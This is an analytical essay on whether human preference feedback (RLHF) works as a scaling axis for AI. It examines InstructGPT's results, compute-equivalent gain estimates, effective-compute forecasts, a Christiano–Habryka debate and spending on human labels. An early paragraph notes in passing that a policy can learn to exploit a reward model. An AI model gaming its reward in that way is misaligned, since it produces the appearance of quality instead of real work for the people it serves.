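Rubrics combine human and AI judgement. An expert writes down what a good answer to a particular question must contain, and a model checks each answer against the list. A constitution is similar but applies the same principles to every question. One rubric can score any number of answers, though the model may still misread it. Such criteria seem to help human judges too, since Liu and colleagues got more useful labels from annotators who had notes on what a good answer needed.

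Training on checkable tasks does not reliably improve performance on other tasks. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model's score rose while the other's fell. A developer who wants better essays or advice still needs a reward for them. A program cannot check these against a known answer, so the reward has to come from people or from a model that imitates their judgement, and a policy can still learn to exploit that model.

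## How forecasters and developers have used the claim

People soon based advice and forecasts on the InstructGPT result, although the experiment behind it had not compared different amounts of preference feedback. Some dropped the conditions attached to the result, and others tried to turn it into a number they could combine with compute.

### From a research result to buying advice

Scale AI, which sells human-labelled data, recruited some of the contractors who trained InstructGPT. In November 2022 it published a write-up of a talk by Long Ouyang, the first author of OpenAI's paper. The write-up, *OpenAI's InstructGPT* (Andresen, 2022), presented the main finding under the heading "Invest in human feedback rather than bigger models".

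The text under the heading is milder. In Andresen's paraphrase, Ouyang said that it *could* make more sense to spend a budget on feedback data than on compute. The paper had limited that conclusion to the costs of the time and to the kinds of task OpenAI's customers brought. The heading omits both limits and turns a finding about the first batch of labels into a general rule about how to spend additional money. Scale had an obvious interest in that rule, though the experiment does support the advice for a company with no feedback at all.

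Andresen did not call feedback an axis or a dimension of scaling, and it is unclear who first did. In online debates about how close AI was to human-level intelligence, some people took InstructGPT to show that minor additions to a trained model can bring huge gains in capability, although OpenAI's main result was about what raters preferred.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Many forecasters project AI progress from the growth of computing power, so they need to express other improvements in the same unit. Tom Davidson and three colleagues proposed a way to do this in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They take a model trained with compute C, apply a technique such as fine-tuning, and measure its score on a test. They estimate how much compute, C′, it would take to train a model that reaches the same score without the technique. The compute-equivalent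 gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the technique improves the score on that test as much as using five times the training compute would.

Davidson and colleagues calculated gains from published results, usually as lower bounds, and ran no experiments themselves. They found that most of the techniques they surveyed helped as much as multiplying compute by more than 5, and some as much as multiplying it by more than 20.

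Human input accounts for several of these gains. In *WebGPT*, eight times as many demonstrations improved the model more than a 13-fold increase in parameters did. In a mathematics experiment by Lightman and colleagues, people marked each step of a solution right or wrong. A model trained on those marks was about 8 percentage points better at picking correct solutions than one trained only on whether the final answer was right. Since 200 times the compute had added 20 points, Davidson and colleagues estimated that the marks helped as much as 200^(8/20), or about 8, times the compute would. Only the *WebGPT* figure compares two amounts of the same kind of human data, as a claim about scaling requires.

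For InstructGPT the calculation is simple. OpenAI trained every size of GPT-3 on the same 300 billion tokens, so the tokens cancel in C ≈ 6ND and the ratio of compute equals the ratio of parameters:

C′/C = 175 billion / 1.3 billion ≈ 135

Raters preferred the smaller model, so the gain on rater preference is more than 135.

Davidson and colleagues give a much larger figure, more than 3,900, by multiplying their lower bounds of 30 for demonstrations and 130 for preference training. (A footnote multiplies 4 by 130 instead and gets 520.) The 30 presumably describes the 6-billion-parameter SFT model. The argument is then that the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT does at least as well as the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, which in turn does at least as well as a base model 30 times its size, with more than 5 trillion parameters. OpenAI had no base model that large for raters to judge, and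 the second comparison assumes that a gain found at 6 billion parameters also holds at 175 billion.

The researchers themselves call the rater-preference figure overly optimistic because reinforcement learning had optimised the model for exactly that measure. They also suspect that the combined gain from several techniques is much lower than the product of the separate gains.

InstructGPT's reported results show no gain on many standard tests. The scores given earlier for the 1.3-billion-parameter models allow a rough estimate of the compute-equivalent gain, assuming that a base model's score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. For example, on translation from French, training with 135 times the compute raised the base model's score by 8.5 points, while InstructGPT's training lowered the small model's score by 3.7. The compute-equivalent gain is therefore 135^(−3.7/8.5), or about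 0.12, so the training did as much harm as cutting the pretraining compute to about an eighth.

| Measure | Change from 135 times the compute | Change from InstructGPT's training | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater preference | Still behind the small InstructGPT | Ahead of the large base model | More than 135 |
| HellaSwag | +24.1 | +0.9 | 1.2 |
| SQuADv2 | +10.9 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| DROP | +9.9 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
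| French to English | +8.5 | −3.7 | 0.12 |

No plausible curve would bring the last four rows near 135, even though a straight line through two points is crude and a difference of one point may be noise. If feedback had multiplied the small model's compute by 135, the model would have scored about 70 on SQuADv2 instead of 58. A multiplier of 1 is also wrong, because raters preferred the small model to the large one. The geometric mean of 1 and 135, about 12, is wrong for both measures.

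Davidson and colleagues found a gain of more than 130 on three benchmarks: TruthfulQA and two sets of summaries. The TruthfulQA result may reflect the base models more than the feedback. In OpenAI's human evaluation, the small InstructGPT was slightly less truthful than the base model of the same size. If it still beat the 175-billion-parameter base model on the same measure, the base models must have become less truthful as they grew. In that case, no amount of extra compute would match the feedback, and the ratio has no meaning. Davidson and colleagues warn that a high gain can simply mean that compute does not help on a given test. At least one of the gains on summaries may rest on the apparent misprint in OpenAI's scores.

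The method also leaves out the input that matters most here, the time people spend giving feedback. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training InstructGPT took 0.31% of the compute used for pretraining. OpenAI's figures imply nearly 2%, partly because the lower estimate ignores the pretraining text that OpenAI mixed into the reinforcement learning. Neither number includes the contractors' time. In the mathematics experiment, training on the step-by-step marks took about 0.001% of the pretraining compute, but people had to supply 800,000 marks, which would take about 1,100 hours even at five seconds each. A compute-equivalent gain measures how much compute some feedback is worth, but not how much feedback was needed, so it cannot show what ten times as much would be worth.

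### Effective compute and "unhobbling"

Forecasters can multiply a compute-equivalent gain by the actual training compute to get "effective compute". Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains this with a graph of capability against training compute, in which a better technique moves the whole curve to the left by some factor. This is close to the exchange-rate reading of feedback, with compute in place of parameters. It works only if the factor is about the same for every model and every test.

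That condition is doubtful even for pretraining. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its extrapolated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, in logarithmic terms, to two changes whose benefit depends on scale. These were the move from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, and Chinchilla's rebalancing of parameters and data. When gains depend on scale, progress can look unlimited or absent depending on which older model researchers choose for comparison. With human feedback, measured progress also depends on the choice of test.

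Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays forecasting human-level AI by 2027, comes close to treating feedback as a scaling axis but does not do so. It divides the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 into three "axes": more compute, more efficient algorithms and "unhobbling", which means changes that let a model use abilities it already has. His list of these changes begins with RLHF, followed by step-by-step reasoning, scaffolding (programs that organise a model's work), tools and longer context. He proposes measuring progress on all three axes in factors of ten of effective compute, and cites InstructGPT as a case in which, judged by rater preference, RLHF was worth more than a hundredfold increase in model size.

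But a few pages later, he says that unhobbling is hard to put on that scale. His total of 4.5 to 6 factors of ten from GPT-2 to GPT-4 covers only compute and algorithms, and he lists "major" unhobbling gains separately.

He was right to leave RLHF out of the total, because anyone who adds it first has to choose a test. With the 135-fold gain on rater preference, the total becomes 6.6 to 8.1 factors of ten, and with the 3,900-fold figure it becomes 8.1 to 9.6. With SQuADv2 as the test, the total would hardly change.

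Aschenbrenner expects further unhobbling in the years after GPT-4 to come from models that know the user's work, reason for longer and operate a computer, not from collecting more preference labels. He treats RLHF as a step developers have already taken, from base model to chatbot, which is much closer to the one-time shift than to a continuing dimension of scaling.

Some critics complained that Aschenbrenner's factors of ten were not a real unit, since researchers can count a computer's operations but can only guess at the equivalent for unhobbling. A defender replied that each axis was defined clearly enough and that Aschenbrenner had admitted the third, unhobbling, was rough. The admission is fair, but a rough estimate becomes a bigger problem when someone multiplies it by the others, because its error carries into the total.

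*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that effective compute from pretraining grows more than tenfold a year. It multiplies this by a further threefold for post-training improvements, based on an informal estimate from Anthropic, which gives about thirtyfold a year in total. Post-training supplies roughly a third of that growth on a logarithmic scale. The paper counts RLHF among the improvements made between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

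A one-time shift, however large, cannot sustain an annual growth rate. For post-training to keep contributing a factor of three every year, developers have to keep finding new techniques or keep gaining from more of the old ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* acknowledges that nearly all the improvements behind the estimate date from 2022 and 2023, and that period is too short to show whether the gains will continue.

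### Feedback in recent forecasting models

Formal forecasting models tend to have no separate place for human feedback. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) predicts the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI system completes half the time. Its core equations are

Y = F(A·C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

Y is the length of task, C is training compute and A is a multiplier for better algorithms. In the second equation, A grows with E, the compute developers use for experiments. β and λ are constants, and this β is unrelated to the earlier ones. Feedback can affect Y only by raising A, which depends on experiments rather than people's labour, so in this model a shortage of chips would slow progress but a shortage of expert raters would not.

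*GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effects on the economy, likewise uses effective compute as its core input, calculated from hardware and algorithmic efficiency. Its developers argue that few other factors predict AI progress as well as compute adjusted for better software. That may be a reasonable simplification for a model of the whole economy, but it assumes that human feedback is not a separate input.

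Forecasters can also work backwards from performance. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces the older method to a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who converted expected algorithmic progress into an equivalent increase in training compute. The AI Futures model instead infers effective compute from the length of the tasks that systems can complete. Its estimate therefore includes any benefit of human feedback on those tasks, along with the effects of everything else developers changed. This avoids having to add up incompatible gains, but it can't show how much of the progress came from feedback.

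Estimates based only on pretraining have the opposite problem. They miss the benefits of post-training and distillation, as one commenter points out on the LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* suggests that tests of models acting as agents would probably show faster progress than MMLU, because they would reflect post-training better, but its author could not find good data. For Alibaba's Qwen models at a fixed amount of compute, the same post gives gains of about 1x to 10x a year, a range wide enough to fit either a large effect of feedback or none.

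Regulators face the same problem when they use compute to decide which models need oversight. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, written with members of Google DeepMind's policy staff, says that pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Compute was then a reasonable proxy for what a model could do, but distillation, synthetic data, reward models and reasoning training have since made it less reliable.

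Davidson and colleagues had recommended that developers keep a safety buffer by applying protective measures before a model reaches a worrying level of ability, in case later techniques improve it. Developers should set the size of that buffer by testing for the dangerous abilities directly. A regulator who used the figure of 3,900 instead would treat a very small model as equal to a huge one because raters liked its answers.

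### How much RLHF changed the pace of progress

In early 2023, Paul Christiano, who had helped invent RLHF, and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed about whether the method had sped up AI development. Christiano argued that it mattered little to companies' revenue at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and other simple techniques could fix many of the obvious problems. Habryka found this baffling so soon after the success of ChatGPT. He regarded RLHF as roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and guessed that ChatGPT alone had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have.

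Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved a great deal since GPT-3. He saw only a modest difference between text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained on examples, and text-davinci-003, which it had trained with RLHF. He thought ChatGPT would have been about as successful if OpenAI had trained it on good dialogues instead. He believed it drew so much attention because the public had underestimated language models, and that people would soon have realized this anyway.

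InstructGPT's results partly support each of them. At 175 billion parameters, raters preferred the RLHF model to the SFT model 73% of the time, so it is hard to say the SFT model did "nearly as well". But a prompt and demonstrations together had already closed a large part of the gap between GPT-3 and the RLHF model, so Habryka was wrong to credit RLHF with nearly all of the improvement. Neither result shows how many customers would have paid for the SFT model.

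Habryka later offered Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as a test case. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had released it without RLHF, and it coped much worse than ChatGPT with users who tried to provoke it. Habryka took this as evidence that supervised training alone did not produce a viable product. Another participant added that average scores on ordinary tasks may be a poor guide to how a model behaves under deliberate abuse. This caution also applies to most of the win rates that researchers use to measure the effect of feedback. However, Sydney supports Habryka's conclusion only if outsiders guessed correctly about how Microsoft trained it.

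Much of the remaining disagreement was about whether someone else would have done the same work. Christiano believed that John Schulman's team at OpenAI would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good, but Habryka doubted it. They could have agreed on every measurement and still disagreed about this, because a technique can be extremely valuable even if companies would have adopted it at about the same time without its inventors.

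Habryka and Christiano ended up closer than they began. Habryka was counting $200–500 billion of AI investment a year, which makes $10 billion only 2–5% of the total, and Christiano was willing to accept the figure on that definition. Christiano estimated that without the release of ChatGPT, advanced AI would arrive one to four weeks later, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Both were guesses about a product's effect on investors, and they can't be converted into a return on preference labels.

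Lambert objects to the related dismissal of RLHF as "just style transfer". He argues that style is central to the value of RLHF and that improving it benefits both users and the model's capability. The benefit to users is easy to accept, but the benefit to capability depends on the test, as the compute-equivalent gains for InstructGPT show.

### Size as a precondition

Scale's heading presents feedback and larger models as alternatives, whereas Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, has described larger models as a prerequisite for feedback. In a recorded conversation with his co-founders, he said that the whole reason for scaling models up had been that smaller ones were not smart enough for RLHF. Another founder, Chris, added that their safety team had also wanted to forecast AI trends so that others would take it seriously, and Amodei agreed. RLHF was therefore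 not the only reason, but the remark suggests that some of the people who built GPT-3 thought feedback required larger models.

Christiano said that most of the work meant to follow RLHF, such as having models debate each other or break problems into parts, had not gone well with GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with later models. He had expected it to become interesting with models about a hundred times smaller than it turned out to need.

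Anthropic's experiments support a weaker version of the idea, since RLHF lowered average benchmark scores for small models but not for large ones. Yet raters liked OpenAI's smallest feedback-trained models as assistants and as summarisers. The model size at which feedback becomes useful seems to depend on what the feedback is meant to teach. Summarising a Reddit post, for example, probably takes much less ability than following a written critique.

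If a model must reach a certain size to benefit fully from human feedback, feedback can't substitute for a bigger model below that size, and part of the money a developer spends on labels is wasted until the model grows. Once the model is large enough, the developer still needs to know how much the next batch of labels will add.

### What spending on human data can show

Growing budgets for human data suggest that the labels still help, since companies would probably stop paying for them otherwise, but they don't prove it. *Scaling human feedback*, a Stanford thesis, predicts that demand for specialised human data will keep growing as models take on more tasks. It also calls the current ways of collecting feedback unsustainable because they require so much money and effort.

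In principle, the share of a budget that goes to labels could help to distinguish the readings of feedback. Suppose a developer spends x on compute and y on labels, and each reduces its own part of the error by a power law, with exponents a and c. The best split makes the last dollar equally useful on both sides, which gives

y/x = (c × remaining feedback penalty) / (a × remaining compute penalty)

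If the exponents are equal, the share of the budget spent on labels stays constant as the budget grows. Under the one-time shift, the benefit of further labels falls exponentially. Each tenfold increase in compute spending then justifies only a fixed extra amount for labels, so their share eventually shrinks towards zero. If the share held steady for years while compute budgets grew a hundredfold, that would be evidence against a one-time shift.

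Actual budgets are much harder to interpret. If a developer collects feedback on medicine one year and on law the next, each effort may level off while total spending keeps rising. The rising total would then reflect a series of one-time shifts, and would not be evidence that ten times as many labels on medicine would help.

Spending is also a poor measure of how much feedback was collected, because wages vary. InstructGPT's feedback took about 20,000 hours. At $50 an hour, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would have cost $1 million. At $200 an hour for specialists, the same number of labels would have cost $4 million. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of around $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4. Higher wages alone would raise spending on feedback from 2% to 8% of that amount.

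"Human data" covers more than preference labels. The same budget may pay people to write demonstrations, mathematics problems, tests for computer programs or rubrics for an AI judge, so total spending could rise while the number of comparisons falls. The revenue of a company such as Scale is an even less direct measure, because it combines all these kinds of work at changing prices. It can show that developers consider human work worth paying for, but not whether another hundred thousand labels of the kind InstructGPT used would improve a model already trained on such labels.
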